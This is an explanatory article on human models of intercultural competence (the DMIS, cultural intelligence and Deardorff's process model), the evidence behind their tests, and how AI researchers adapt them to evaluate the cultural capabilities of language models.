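# Using Human Models of Intercultural Competence to Evaluate AI Systems

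## Intercultural competence and the three human models

Intercultural competence is the ability to deal effectively and appropriately with people of other cultures. Psychologists and educators have studied it for about forty years, largely because universities, companies and aid agencies were sending people abroad and needed to know how to prepare them. These researchers have produced several models of what the ability involves. AI researchers now use these models and their vocabulary to design and name tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

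A developer whose chatbot correctly answers most questions about weddings, funerals and table manners in forty countries may want to call it "culturally competent". In research on people, that term means much more than answering such questions correctly, and how much more depends on the model of competence being used. AI papers are often vague about this. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) examined recent tests of language models and found "cultural awareness", "cultural sensitivity" and "cultural competence" used as synonyms, sometimes within a single paper. It was not a systematic review, so it gives no figure for how common this is.

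### Effective and appropriate

The definition requires behaviour to be appropriate and, separately, effective. Behaviour is appropriate if it breaks no rule that the people involved value, and effective if it achieves an objective that they value. Darla Deardorff, an American scholar of international education, takes this wording from the communication researcher Brian Spitzberg in her 2004 dissertation, *The Identification and Assessment of Intercultural Competence as a Student Outcome*.

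Effectiveness and appropriateness often go together, but it is possible to achieve one without the other. Imagine a manager who needs to know whether a foreign supplier will deliver on time. She asks him bluntly in front of his staff and gets an honest "no", which is effective because she can change her plans, but it humiliates him. The next month she asks privately and tactfully, but she can't tell from his courteous answer when he will deliver. A chatbot can fail in both ways too. Nejadgholi and colleagues use the example of a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. A draft in flawless honorifics that never mentions the mistake would be appropriate but useless, while two blunt sentences might settle the matter but damage the relationship. A single score that averaged effectiveness and appropriateness would hide which of them the chatbot had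 missed.

### The Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity

The Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity (DMIS) is the oldest of the three models that AI researchers borrow most often. Milton Bennett, who taught communication at Portland State University, developed it from fifteen years of teaching and training (*A Developmental Approach to Training for Intercultural Sensitivity*, Bennett 1986). The model arranges the ways a person can experience cultural difference into a sequence of six stages, and *A Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity* (Bennett 2011) lists things that learners typically say at each.

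| Stage | How the person experiences difference | Typical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Does not notice it, or has only crude categories such as "foreigner" | "All big cities are the same—lots of buildings, too many cars, McDonalds." |
| Defense | Divides the world into "us" and "them" and ranks one above the other | "My culture should be a model for the rest of the world." |
| Minimization | Admits that customs differ but thinks this trivial beside what all people share | "If people are really honest, they'll recognize that some values are universal." |
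| Acceptance | Sees their own culture as one of several workable ways to organise life | "People in other cultures are different in ways I hadn't thought of before." |
| Adaptation | Can take up another culture's point of view and act from it | "To solve this dispute, I'm going to have to change my approach." |
| Integration | Moves among several cultures and is not defined by any one of them | "Everywhere is home, if you know enough about how things work there." |

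In Denial, Defense and Minimization, the person treats their own culture as the centre of reality, which is the usual meaning of "ethnocentric". Bennett coined the opposite term, "ethnorelative", for Acceptance, Adaptation and Integration.

Bennett's model ranks open hostility above indifference, because people must notice a difference before they can feel threatened by it. Bennett also places the returned traveller who despises his compatriots and adores his hosts in the Defense stage. He calls this "reversal", because the traveller is still ranking cultures, even if he looks enlightened. Minimization is the easiest stage to mistake for real sensitivity. Bennett's example is the remark that we are all God's children, made about people who do not believe in the same god. A person at the Acceptance stage may still dislike a foreign custom, but not simply because it differs from their own.

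In *Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity*, Bennett (2017) recalls that the model's first purpose was to help trainers decide "what to do next" in a course. A trainer listens to the group, works out which stage its members are in, and picks an exercise to match. An evening of Mexican food and music helps people in Denial, who need to notice that cultural difference exists, but does little for people at other stages. With people in Defense, the trainer emphasizes what cultures have in common. Bennett warns that introducing deep differences too soon can make them more hostile.

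In *The Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity for Experiencing Otherness*, Bennett (2025) describes sensitivity as a capacity for perceiving others in complex ways, and competent behaviour as what a person may do with that capacity. He objects to treating the DMIS as a model of knowledge, attitudes and skills, and calls confusing it with "intercultural competence" the thorniest misunderstanding of it. Someone can know a great deal about foreign cultures and remain ethnocentric, or imitate foreign manners perfectly while looking down on the people they imitate.

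### Cultural intelligence

The organisational scholars Christopher Earley and Soon Ang introduced cultural intelligence, or CQ, in 2003 to address the expensive failure of international assignments. According to Nejadgholi and colleagues, companies were sending capable people abroad who then ran into trouble because of stereotypes and crude generalisations, and CQ was meant to help companies choose and prepare them better. *CQ Research Summary* (2025), a document from the company that sells CQ assessments, reports that Earley and Ang began with three factors: motivation, cognition and behaviour. Ang and her co-workers soon added metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

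Oxford Bibliographies' *Cultural Intelligence* (2024) gives compact definitions of the resulting four capabilities. An engineer on her first posting abroad can illustrate them:

- Cognitive CQ is knowledge about cultures and how they resemble and differ from one another. The engineer has read that in her new office people rarely contradict a senior colleague in a meeting.
- Metacognitive CQ is the mental capability to acquire and understand such knowledge. She notices that she has been taking silence for agreement, doubts it, and plans to check.
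- Motivational CQ is interest and confidence in dealing with other cultures. After a bad week she still wants to go to the team dinner.
- Behavioural CQ is the capability to vary one's behaviour. She slows down, softens her questions and leaves longer pauses.

The scheme comes from the psychologist Robert Sternberg's work on where intelligence resides in a person. Ang and Van Dyne (2007) follow him in treating metacognition, cognition and motivation as mental and only behaviour as observable. They present CQ as a specific form of intelligence for culturally diverse situations. *CQ Research Summary* states that CQ, unlike general intelligence as most people think of it, should improve with training and travel.

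Unlike the DMIS, which places a person on a line, CQ gives a profile of four capabilities. The engineer might have a lot of knowledge and little motivation, and the model sets no fixed order for acquiring the capabilities. CQ is usually defined as the capability to function effectively in culturally diverse situations. This definition mentions effectiveness but not appropriateness, the other demand in the definition of intercultural competence. Appropriateness comes in indirectly, through the ability to vary one's behaviour.

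### The process model and Byram's model

Deardorff began with the problem that intercultural competence had no agreed definition. American universities were promising to produce interculturally competent graduates, but few had said what that meant or how they would know if they had succeeded. For her dissertation, she used the Delphi technique, in which a researcher questions a panel of experts over several rounds to see whether their answers converge.

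Deardorff asked 23 experts, most of them Western, two open questions: what constitutes intercultural competence, and how best to measure it. She sorted their answers into 98 items. Eighteen of the experts then rated each item from 1 to 4, and she kept the 76 with an average of at least 2.5. In the last round, the experts accepted or rejected each remaining item. She analysed 20 completed forms and counted an item as agreed if at least 80% of the panel accepted it. Forty-four items met this threshold, compared with 64 when university administrators voted on the same list.

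Under the definition that the panel rated highest, people are interculturally competent if they can draw on what they know, their skills and their attitudes to communicate with people of other cultures both effectively and appropriately. Nineteen of the 20 panelists accepted this definition. The only item all 20 accepted was understanding other people's world views.

From the agreed items Deardorff drew the process model, a cycle with five components:

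1. Attitudes: respect for other cultures, openness, and curiosity, including tolerance of ambiguity.
2. Knowledge and comprehension: awareness of one's own culture, deep knowledge of others, and a sense of how language works in its social setting.
3. Skills: listening, observing, evaluating, analysing, interpreting and relating.
4. The internal outcome: a shift in the person's frame of reference, towards flexibility, empathy and an ethnorelative view.
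5. The external outcome: effective and appropriate behaviour in an actual encounter.

Deardorff's cycle starts with attitudes, and each encounter feeds into the next round. A person can go directly from good attitudes to an encounter and do passably well, but Deardorff expects a better result from someone who has gone through the whole cycle, including the internal shift. Deardorff (2019) also wants assessment to focus more on the process than on the end result.

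The study is often cited as an expert consensus, which is fair for the components of intercultural competence, although Deardorff chose the 80% cutoff after seeing the votes, because there was a natural break there. The panel voted on a list of items. Deardorff herself drew the arrows between the components, and she left it to later research to find out how useful that arrangement was. An AI evaluator who cites the process model can therefore claim expert agreement that openness, for example, is part of intercultural competence, but not that openness has to come before knowledge.

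Deardorff cites Michael Byram, a British scholar of language education, in support of giving attitudes priority. Byram's own model, which also appears in some AI benchmarks, comes from *Teaching and Assessing Intercultural Communicative Competence* (1997), a book for teachers of foreign languages. It has five elements: attitudes, knowledge, skills of interpreting and relating, skills of discovery and interaction, and critical cultural awareness, which is the ability to judge practices in one's own and other cultures by explicit criteria. Byram's ideal learner is an "intercultural speaker" who can mediate between two groups, which he thought was a better goal than passing for a native. Language is central to his model, but Deardorff's panel was less sure about its role, and only 10 of the 20 members accepted a definition based on interacting with foreigners in a foreign language.

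### One person, three descriptions

Because the models describe different kinds of thing, they can give quite different accounts of the same person. A retired diplomat, for example, might speak four languages, know the etiquette of a dozen capitals, and believe that everyone basically wants what he wants. On the DMIS he would be at Minimization, however much he knows about other cultures. His CQ profile would show high cognitive CQ, probably high behavioural CQ, and perhaps weak metacognitive CQ, since he never questions his assumption. In the process model, he would have much of the knowledge component but lack the internal outcome, a shift in frame of reference.

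None of these descriptions is wrong, but each suits a different purpose. Bennett's helps a trainer plan the next session, the CQ profile helps an employer decide whether to send him to Jakarta, and Deardorff's helps a university judge whether he is still learning. A chatbot developer has none of these purposes, and so has to say which of the three descriptions, if any, "competent" refers to.

### What the models take for granted about a person

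The three models differ, but they share assumptions about the person they describe. Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that all three describe human experience, motivation and behaviour, and they derive a separate taxonomy for AI from the models. The models' developers seldom stated these assumptions because their subjects were human and they had no reason to.

All three models assume a person who persists over time. In the DMIS, people mostly move in one direction and do not easily become ethnocentric again after reaching the ethnorelative stages, although Bennett allows that a person in Minimization can slip back to Defense. Deardorff calls intercultural competence lifelong. CQ is something a person has, can improve, and takes to the next posting. Arasaratnam (2016), in *Intercultural Competence*, notes that researchers have also studied competence as a product of the situation, which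 the people present create together. Deardorff's experts were divided, with 13 of the 20 agreeing that measurement is specific to context, situation and relation, which fell short of her threshold.

The three models also assume that this lasting person has a home culture. Bennett measures competence abroad against how easily people communicate in their native culture. *Becoming Interculturally Competent*, a chapter on the DMIS, describes Denial as the default for anyone who has grown up in a single culture. Deardorff's knowledge component includes awareness of one's own culture, which presupposes having one. The assumption is least visible in CQ, but even there a "culturally diverse" situation is one in which some people are foreign to the person whose CQ is being assessed.

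The models also include feelings and motives. Respect and curiosity are attitudes, and empathy, for Bennett, involves coming to feel that an unfamiliar way of behaving is the appropriate one. CQ includes motivation as one of its four capabilities, and a university textbook chapter, *Intercultural Communication Competence*, says that the other components hardly matter without the motivation to communicate across cultures. Nineteen of Deardorff's 20 experts agreed that assessing intercultural competence involves more than observable performance. This is awkward for anyone testing a chatbot, who must rely mostly on its observable performance.

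Finally, the person has a history of encounters with other cultures. People leave Denial because they meet others whom they can no longer ignore, and they leave Minimization when real differences keep contradicting their assumption that everybody is alike. How they interpret these encounters matters more than how many they have. Bennett thought that acquiring a second cultural world view probably takes a substantial period of living abroad, but that living abroad is not enough by itself. Children of expatriates may grow up comfortable in two cultures and still be as ethnocentric as anyone else towards a third.

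### Testing a language model

In a standard test of a language model, the evaluator writes a prompt, such as a question, a request or a scene to continue, and scores the model's response. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the answer with a key. For free text, the evaluator needs human raters or an LLM judge, which is a second language model that grades the first one's output. A benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts with a scoring rule, and its result is usually an average over all of them.

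Testing a model differs from testing a student. Unless the evaluator sets up a longer conversation, the model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next. The same prompt may also produce different responses, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. The score applies only to the version of the model tested and the instructions it was given, so it may change if a developer changes the hidden instructions that precede every conversation.

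Evaluators can collect evidence through self-reports or performance tests. In a self-report, the person or model rates statements such as "I enjoy meeting people from other cultures". The best-known questionnaires for the DMIS and CQ work this way. In a performance test, the person or model performs a task, such as writing the apology to the older colleague, and the evaluator scores the result.

Either way, the score is meant to represent something that nobody can observe directly, which psychologists call a construct. Intercultural sensitivity is a construct, as are intelligence and shyness. Nejadgholi and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on AI measurement that an evaluator should turn a loose idea into an exact definition before building the test. If the test comes first, the construct becomes whatever the questions happen to cover.

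A test is reliable if it gives roughly the same result when the evaluator repeats it on another day, rewords the questions slightly or uses a different rater. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports what someone concludes from the score. Bennett regards the DMIS as a theory built from observation, and judges it instead by whether it fits what trainers see and helps them. He thinks it does well by that standard. But its usefulness to trainers is little evidence that a score on a chatbot's product page supports the conclusions readers draw from it.

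The example of the developer with the forty countries shows that a reliable score can have little validity. Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 90% of a thousand multiple-choice questions about customs this week and again next week. The score is reliable, and it is good evidence that the chatbot can pick out correct statements about the customs on the list. But it is weak evidence that the chatbot is culturally competent under any of the three models. Such knowledge is one of four capabilities in CQ and part of one of five components in the process model, and it does not determine the stage in the DMIS.

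## How well the human tests work on people

A developer who wants better evidence than a quiz about customs can adapt the tests that psychologists already use on people. The adapted test will keep the weaknesses of the original, although the originals have thousands of respondents and decades of research behind them. If a questionnaire cannot tell two of Bennett's stages apart in students, it is unlikely to do so in a chatbot.

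In *Measuring intercultural competence*, Genkova and Schreiber (2025) report over thirty models with more than 300 sub-competences and no agreed definition. They were introducing their own test, so they had some incentive to present the field as disordered. The most relevant tests here are based on the DMIS, CQ and the process model.

### The Intercultural Development Inventory

Bennett and Mitchell Hammer, another American communication scholar, built the Intercultural Development Inventory (IDI) in the late 1990s to place people on the DMIS. It is a self-report questionnaire of 50 statements that the developers drew from interviews about cultural difference. For example, strongly agreeing that people are much the same under the surface counts towards Minimization. A scoring program turns the answers into a position on a line from Denial to Adaptation. It also calculates a second position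 from the same answers, which is closer to how respondents see themselves and usually further towards Adaptation.

Hammer, Bennett and Richard Wiseman published the main validation in 2003. They gave the statements to 591 people and used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of statements people tend to answer alike. The statements for Denial and Defense fell into a single group, and so did those for Acceptance and Adaptation, although the DMIS treats these as four separate stages. Reversal, which Bennett treats as a form of Defense, formed its own group, as did Minimization. The last group concerned the feeling of belonging to no culture.

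In 2011 Hammer reported that the merged stages did separate in a larger sample of 4,763 people from 11 groups. The IDI's scale still does not include Integration, Bennett's sixth stage, so an evaluator who places a chatbot at that stage cannot cite the IDI in support.

Neither validation tests whether people go through the stages in order. Having someone fill in the questionnaire once shows only where they are at that time, and the scoring program assumes Bennett's order from the start. A rise in a class's average after a semester abroad would not show that students followed the order, because the average would also rise if half the class had jumped straight from Defense to Acceptance. Researchers would need to follow the same people through several changes and count how many skipped a stage or went back. The evidence for the order is mainly what Bennett and other trainers have seen in their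 courses. Outsiders also have trouble checking the IDI because its owner sells it and keeps the scoring formula private.

### The Cultural Intelligence Scale

The Cultural Intelligence Scale, or CQS, is shorter, and its questions are public. Carnegie Mellon University's *Cultural Intelligence Scale* page for teachers allows students five minutes to complete the test. Respondents rate 20 statements from 1 to 7, so totals run from 20 to 140. Four of the statements are about metacognitive CQ, six about cognitive CQ, and five each about motivational and behavioural CQ, according to *Cultural Intelligence and Migration Intentions Among Nursing and Midwifery Students*. One metacognitive statement is about how conscious respondents are of the cultural knowledge they use with people from other cultures.

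Ang, Van Dyne and their co-workers expected the answers to fall into four groups, one for each capability, and in their original samples the answers did. An Italian validation, *The Cultural Intelligence Scale (CQS)*, reports results for 337 people in the United States and 447 in Singapore. The four-group model fitted the answers from both countries well, and it fitted about as well when the researchers required each question to be tied to its capability equally strongly in both.

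Later researchers have disagreed about how many things the CQS measures. *A Bi-Factor Theory of the Four-Factor Model of Cultural Intelligence* (Rockstuhl and Van Dyne, 2018) describes how some add everything into one score, some keep four, and others merge or split the four. In South Africa, DaSilva (2016) found that four factors fitted the data, but that metacognitive and behavioural CQ overlapped too much to be clearly separate. Rockstuhl and Van Dyne propose one general factor that all the questions share, plus four specific ones. In their data, the specific factors explain an additional 2.5% of the differences in people's intercultural judgment and 5.8% of those in their task performance, so a four-part profile gives an employer some information that the total leaves out, but not much.

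Rockstuhl and Van Dyne also give the fullest account of what CQS scores predict. Their meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies, covers 199 samples and 44,155 people. The table shows correlations between CQS scores and each outcome, where 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means they have no straight-line relation.

| Outcome | Metacognitive | Cognitive | Motivational | Behavioural |
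|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment of intercultural scenarios | .26 | .20 | .16 | .16 |
| Adjustment to another culture, mostly self-rated | .37 | .33 | .49 | .34 |
| Task performance, rated by others | .31 | .15 | .21 | .38 |

Rockstuhl and Van Dyne corrected these figures for imprecise measurement, which made them somewhat higher than the raw ones. The highest, .49, is mostly a correlation between self-reports. People who say they enjoy other cultures also tend to say they have settled in well. Across all the studies, the four capabilities correlate with leadership at .43 to .51, but the correlations were only .12 to .26 when somebody other than the respondent rated the leadership. Just three or four samples had such ratings.

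Knowledge is the weakest of the four capabilities at predicting how others rate someone's work. After Rockstuhl and Van Dyne controlled for the general factor and the other three capabilities, its links with task performance (−.10) and leadership (−.19) became negative. One explanation they offer is "sophisticated stereotyping", in which people who have learned a lot about a culture apply that knowledge rigidly to everyone they meet. The negative figures may also be a by-product of the overlap between the capabilities, because the simple correlations are positive. But even those correlations are low, so a knowledge score is a poor substitute for measuring the other three capabilities.

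Van Dyne helped to develop the CQS. According to the paper, CQ explains a further 39% of the differences in task performance beyond personality, intelligence and experience, yet in the main analysis it explains only 19% on its own. A predictor can add more than it explains alone, but this is unusual, so the 39% figure needs particular caution. Outside reviewers have been mostly favourable but less confident. In a 2013 review of tests of cross-cultural competence, David Matsumoto and Hyisung Hwang called the evidence for CQ promising. Fang, Schei and Selart (2018), in *Hype or hope*, still listed the lack of objective measures among the field's open problems.

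### Rubrics for the process model

The process model has no standard questionnaire. Deardorff's experts favoured a mix of methods, including interviews, observation, and judgments by the student and by others. In practice, universities often grade work with a rubric, which describes several levels of achievement. The best-known rubric comes from the Association of American Colleges and Universities and draws on Deardorff and Bennett. A teacher might read a student's essay about a semester in Ghana and give it up to four points for each of six qualities: cultural self-awareness, knowledge of other world views, empathy, communication, curiosity and openness.

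A rubric at least applies to something the student has produced, but a student who writes well and knows how reflection is supposed to sound can earn full marks for openness without having been very open in Accra. Even if two teachers agreed on the grade, that would not show how the student behaved there. The grades also don't test the order of development in Deardorff's cycle, because a teacher can score all six qualities without knowing which came first.

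The components have some support beyond Deardorff's panel. Susan Goldstein's *Reducing Ethnocultural Bias in Assessing Students' Intercultural Competence* (2025) cites a study in which Gierke and colleagues asked students to define intercultural competence in their own words. Students in the United States and international students in Germany named the same kinds of components, including knowledge, attitudes and external outcomes. But the students in the United States gave priority to knowledge, while those in Germany gave priority to outcomes. Weighting all the rows of a rubric equally is therefore a judgment about priorities, on which even these two groups differed.

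### Self-report against performance

Robert Sternberg, whose theory of intelligence underlies CQ, has developed a performance test as an alternative to self-reports such as the IDI and the CQS. In *Cultural Intelligence: What Is It and How Can It Effectively Be Measured?* (2022), Sternberg, Siriner and colleagues gave the test to 114 students at a selective American university, along with the CQS and several other tests.

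The performance test consists of 24 problems, half set on a business trip and half on a holiday. In one, the traveller is about to go through customs on the way home when a vaguely familiar woman hands over an unmarked, gift-wrapped box. She says it is a farewell present from the organisation the traveller has been negotiating with. Refusing it might offend, but the traveller doesn't know what is inside. Students wrote down what they would do, and three trained graders marked each answer from 0 to 5.

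Among the 114 students, scores on the performance test and the CQS correlated at only .14, which is too low to distinguish from zero in a group that size. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to .3. The performance test also correlated more strongly than the CQS with two tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles (.35 and .23, compared with .02 and .09). Sternberg and colleagues conclude that the performance test measures an ability and the CQS something closer to an attitude, and that using both gives a better picture than either alone.

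Rockstuhl and Van Dyne found that the CQS does predict judgment in intercultural scenarios, but their raw correlations for judgment were only .13 to .22, similar to Sternberg's .14. The disagreement is mostly over what to call a correlation of that size. It is large enough to detect across thousands of people, but far too small to predict from one person's questionnaire how well they would handle the woman with the box.

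The performance test's marking scheme rewards quantity. One plausible suggestion with little explanation earns one point, while four points require at least three suggestions, explained at some length. A student who would politely, and rightly, decline the box may score lower than one who lists four things to try. Language models easily produce long lists of suggestions, so this scheme would inflate their scores. Students' scores showed no clear link with college grades or admission tests. This suggests that the test measures more than schooling, but nearly all these students had high marks, and such a narrow range makes a link hard to detect.

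In a follow-up, *Cultural Intelligence Deployed in One's Own vs. in a Different Culture* (2023), Sternberg's group partly addressed the marking problem by giving an ethnocentric answer only one point, however many suggestions it contained. The 148 students answered problems set at home as well as abroad, such as one about a new foreign employee who never asks for help and then hands in a confused report. Students who did well at one kind of problem also did well at the other, and the self-report again measured something different. However, the paper cites Schwarzenthal and colleagues (2019) and Chen (2020), whose scenario tests did correlate with self-reported CQ. How closely the two types of test agree may therefore depend on the scenarios and how researchers score them.

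In the largest comparison so far, Rui Wang, Sternberg and colleagues tested 454 university students (157 in the United States, 140 in China and 157 in Greece), and raters from each country marked the answers written there. Petrova (2026), in *General intelligence predicts actual cultural problem solving across three countries*, reports that the performance and self-report tests were "largely unrelated" in all three countries, but does not give the correlations. Performance scores again correlated with abstract reasoning, while self-report scores correlated with personality traits such as extraversion. In Greece, extraverted students also did better on the performance test. The researchers suspect that Greek entrance exams, which emphasise argumentative essays, affected how students approached the open-ended questions, in which case the test partly measures writing practice.

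The case for performance tests would be stronger if researchers had shown that high scorers do better in real encounters. Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown this for theirs. The CQS has more evidence of this kind, from the studies in which supervisors and colleagues did the rating.

Self-reports can also mislead because people who learn more about other cultures may notice more of their own mistakes and rate themselves lower. Goldstein calls this the "intercultural learning paradox" and cites a study in which nursing students with intercultural training were less confident of giving culturally sensitive care than students without it. People can also usually tell which answers look good. A language model may be able to do the same, which matters when evaluators use these questionnaires to test its attitudes.

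### Western models and the outsider's view

Western researchers developed nearly all of these models and tests, and others have mostly used them abroad with little change beyond translation. Goldstein describes the risk as an "imposed etic," a term from cross-cultural psychology for when researchers assume without checking that their own categories mean the same thing everywhere. Etic research studies cultures from the outside with categories chosen beforehand, while emic research takes its categories from inside a single culture.

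Much of her criticism is that the test designers seem to have had in mind someone from a majority group who meets other cultures out of interest. A student whose immigrant parents need her to interpret at the doctor's and in arguments with the landlord crosses cultures every week because she has to. She may be extremely good at it and still not agree that she enjoys it, so she will lose points on a questionnaire that counts enjoyment as competence. A classmate from the majority may score higher simply because he is used to feeling at home.

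The assumption that people start out ethnocentric may not hold in every culture either. Goldstein cites research on trainee teachers from Chile, who did not tend to see their country as the center of the world. Researchers working from within a particular culture have produced different lists of qualities. A scale for Chinese university students includes indirectness, humility and a readiness to compromise. In South Africa, Steyn and Reygan object even to the standard definition, because the "appropriate and effective management" of difference recalls how apartheid governments justified segregation.

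Goldstein's paper is conceptual, so it shows where bias could enter but not how much it shifts scores. To find that out, researchers test for measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to the construct in the same way in two groups. Goldstein cites a review of 68 publications on these instruments, in which only five addressed measurement invariance, and three of those concerned the same cultural intelligence scale.

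The results for the CQS are mixed. *Measurement invariance of the Cultural Intelligence Scale across three countries* (2022) tested the scale on 730 students in Romania, Turkey and Iceland. Their answers fell into the expected four groups, and the links between questions and capabilities were similar in each country. But students with the same level of CQ could still give different ratings depending on their country, so a higher average in Turkey than in Iceland would not show that Turkish students had more cultural intelligence. DaSilva found that the model did not hold equally across race and gender within South Africa, so comparisons inside one country can also be unreliable.

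The parts of intercultural competence seem recognisable in many places, which gives the models some support. The American and Chinese students in Wang and Sternberg's study showed almost the same pattern of results, even though each country used its own raters. Arasaratnam and a colleague collected descriptions of competent people from 37 volunteers in 15 countries, and empathy, motivation and listening came up across them. Goldstein cites evidence that *kanjinshugi*, an awareness of oneself only through one's relationships, describes British and American people too, although Japanese scholars have written of it as distinctively Japanese. But ranking people from different places on one scale requires much stronger evidence, which the tests mostly lack.

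### Choosing a model to borrow from

Of the human models an evaluator could adapt, CQ has the most evidence behind it. Its metacognitive and behavioural capabilities have been the best predictors of how other people rate someone's work. Motivation is the capability most closely linked to settling in abroad, though most of that evidence is self-reported. Knowledge has the weakest predictive record, but it is the easiest capability to turn into a benchmark for a language model.

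The DMIS usefully describes how people respond to difference, and Hammer's larger study gives some support for distinguishing most of its stages. An evaluator can use those descriptions without assuming that a system must pass through one stage to reach the next. The components of the process model are safer to use than their order, since experts and students in more than one country recognise most of them.

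An evaluator can use part of a model without using its questionnaire. People's self-ratings reveal very little about how they handle a written problem, so an evaluator interested in a chatbot's behaviour should start with performance tests. The evaluator would first need to rewrite the marking scheme so that a long list of suggestions earns no extra marks for its length.

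## Deciding which parts of a human model carry over

An evaluator who has picked a human model to borrow from still has to decide what to do about the parts that describe feelings, motives or a personal history, since a chatbot may have nothing that corresponds to them. There are roughly four options, and each has something to be said for it:

- Import the human definition whole. The term keeps the meaning it has in research on people, and nothing drops out just because it is hard to test.
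- Keep only what shows in behaviour. The evaluator can score everything on the list without deciding whether a machine has an inner life.
- Keep the name but define the content afresh. The test can then cover what a chatbot's users need, even if no psychologist ever had to measure it in people.
- Write tests for AI without a human model. The score can't borrow a reputation from research on people, and the evaluator is free to look for failures that people don't have.

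### Importing the definition whole

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the abilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 skills, most of which come from research on human cognition. One domain is cultural competence, and the first of its five skills is "critical cultural self-reflexivity". This means examining "one's own cultural assumptions, implicit biases, social privileges, and positional power", which may unconsciously affect how one treats people from other backgrounds.

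This makes sense for a doctor, who might realise that a patient agrees with her only because she is the doctor. It is much less clear what a chatbot's social privileges are, or what it would do unconsciously. The other four skills also seem to come from training for health and social workers, since their definitions mention eye contact, personal space, a "service user", a "client" and the need to preserve "clinical or professional integrity".

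Fang and colleagues aim to adapt each human ability to something observable in a model, and they left out fine motor control because it has no such counterpart. For moral reasoning, they redefined "moral motivation" as the consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs. They also tell annotators to judge every skill by observable outputs alone. But that instruction doesn't help much with a skill like examining one's privileges unless someone specifies which outputs would show it in a chatbot.

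Evaluators can fill the gap with a reasonable AI counterpart to noticing one's position and power. Developers train language models largely on English-language and Western text, and users may give the answers more authority than they deserve. A chatbot advising on a family quarrel could therefore say that its advice leans on American ideas about independence and ask whether these suit the family. Evaluators would have to write this criterion themselves, though, and two who start from the same human definition could easily write different ones.

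Importing every part of a human model has the advantage of keeping untested skills on the list. Fang and colleagues used their scheme to label 15,934 papers on language models from four large AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. Only 95 studied cultural competence directly. All 95 covered cultural knowledge, and about 60 covered each of two kinds of adaptation, but self-reflexivity was not among the three most common labels. Language models did the labelling, so these counts are approximate. There seems to be a gap in the research, but we can't tell from the counts whether researchers neglected self-reflexivity or its definition gave the labellers nothing to find.

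### Keeping only what shows in behaviour

Bhatt and Diaz (2024) give an early example of selective borrowing in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*. They take their definition from Deardorff and list three agreed components: awareness of one's own position and attitude, knowledge, and skills. In a footnote, they say that for language models they rely only on analogies to knowledge and skills.

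They then asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, to explain topics and write children's stories for people of 193 nationalities. The wording varied more between nationalities than between repeated answers for the same one. In one pair of stories, an American boy called Tommy finds an apple and an Indian boy called Raj plays near a mango tree. These changes are adaptation of a sort, but "beggar" was also among the 15 words most characteristic of GPT-3.5's stories for Indian children. A measure of how much the wording changes would count that as adaptation too, without assessing whether the change was appropriate, as Deardorff's definition requires.

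Nejadgholi and colleagues select the parts much more systematically. They worry that applying the DMIS, CQ and the process model directly to AI would mean treating it as human, so they use the models as "conceptual resources" and ask which parts leave recognisable traces in text. They proceed in three steps.

Evaluators first mark each element of a human model as human-only or observable. They count motivation and attitudes as human-only because these depend on human feeling and intention. The DMIS stages count as observable because each has a typical way of talking. The Defense stage, for instance, can appear in statements such as "our way is more advanced". Metacognitive CQ is partly observable, since a reader can see an AI system hedge or revise an earlier interpretation.

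Next they pool the observable elements and regroup them into three families: knowledge about cultures, framing (how a text presents a cultural difference), and adaptation during an interaction. Finally they turn the families into three levels of AI capability, which they call cultural awareness, cultural sensitivity and cultural competence.

| Human model | Element | Verdict | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
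| DMIS | Denial, Defense, Minimization, Acceptance, Integration | Observable | Sensitivity |
| DMIS | Adaptation | Observable | Competence |
| CQ | Cognitive | Observable | Awareness |
| CQ | Metacognitive | Partly observable | Competence |
| CQ | Behavioural | Observable | Competence |
| CQ | Motivational | Human-only | Dropped |
| Process model | Attitudes | Human-only | Dropped |
| Process model | Knowledge | Observable | Awareness |
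| Process model | Skills | Observable | Competence |
| Process model | Internal outcome | Human-only | Dropped |
| Process model | External outcome | Observable | Competence, with appropriateness also counting towards sensitivity |

The regrouping splits Bennett's sequence of six stages. It moves adaptation to competence, because adapting involves changing one's behavior, and leaves the other five under sensitivity. Bennett thinks people adapt well because they have first come to accept cultural difference. In this taxonomy, a chatbot gets separate, unlinked scores for acceptance and adaptation.

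### The apology at three levels

The user who has to apologise to an older colleague begins the request with "I am from Japan". For that request, the three levels could look like this:

- **Awareness:** The chatbot knows which honorific forms and set phrases a Japanese speaker would use with a senior colleague, and it doesn't invent customs.
- **Sensitivity:** It presents formality as common in many Japanese workplaces, without implying that everybody in Japan behaves the same way or that a blunter email would be more grown-up. Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that "Japanese workplaces value formality" is accurate, but becomes a stereotype if it leaves no room for differences between regions, generations and companies.
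- **Competence:** The user adds that the colleague spent twenty years in Brazil and finds honorifics cold. The chatbot rewrites the draft and keeps to the warmer tone for the rest of the conversation.

Although Nejadgholi and colleagues number the levels from one to three, they say that the boundaries are not rigid and that the capabilities may appear together. An evaluator should probably score each level separately. For example, a chatbot could get the honorifics wrong but respond very well when the user corrects it, and so score badly on awareness and well on competence.

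Under this taxonomy, a system can show competence only in a conversation. An apology that is perfect at the first attempt can show awareness and sensitivity but not competence, even though effective and appropriate behaviour in a single encounter is the external outcome in the process model. The developer of a product that translates one message at a time could never claim cultural competence for it, however good the translations were.

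The definitions of the three levels also omit effectiveness, although the sorting includes it in the external outcome. They mention accuracy, respectful framing and adaptation, but not whether the user got what they came for. The draft in flawless honorifics that never mentions the mistake could do well on all three levels.

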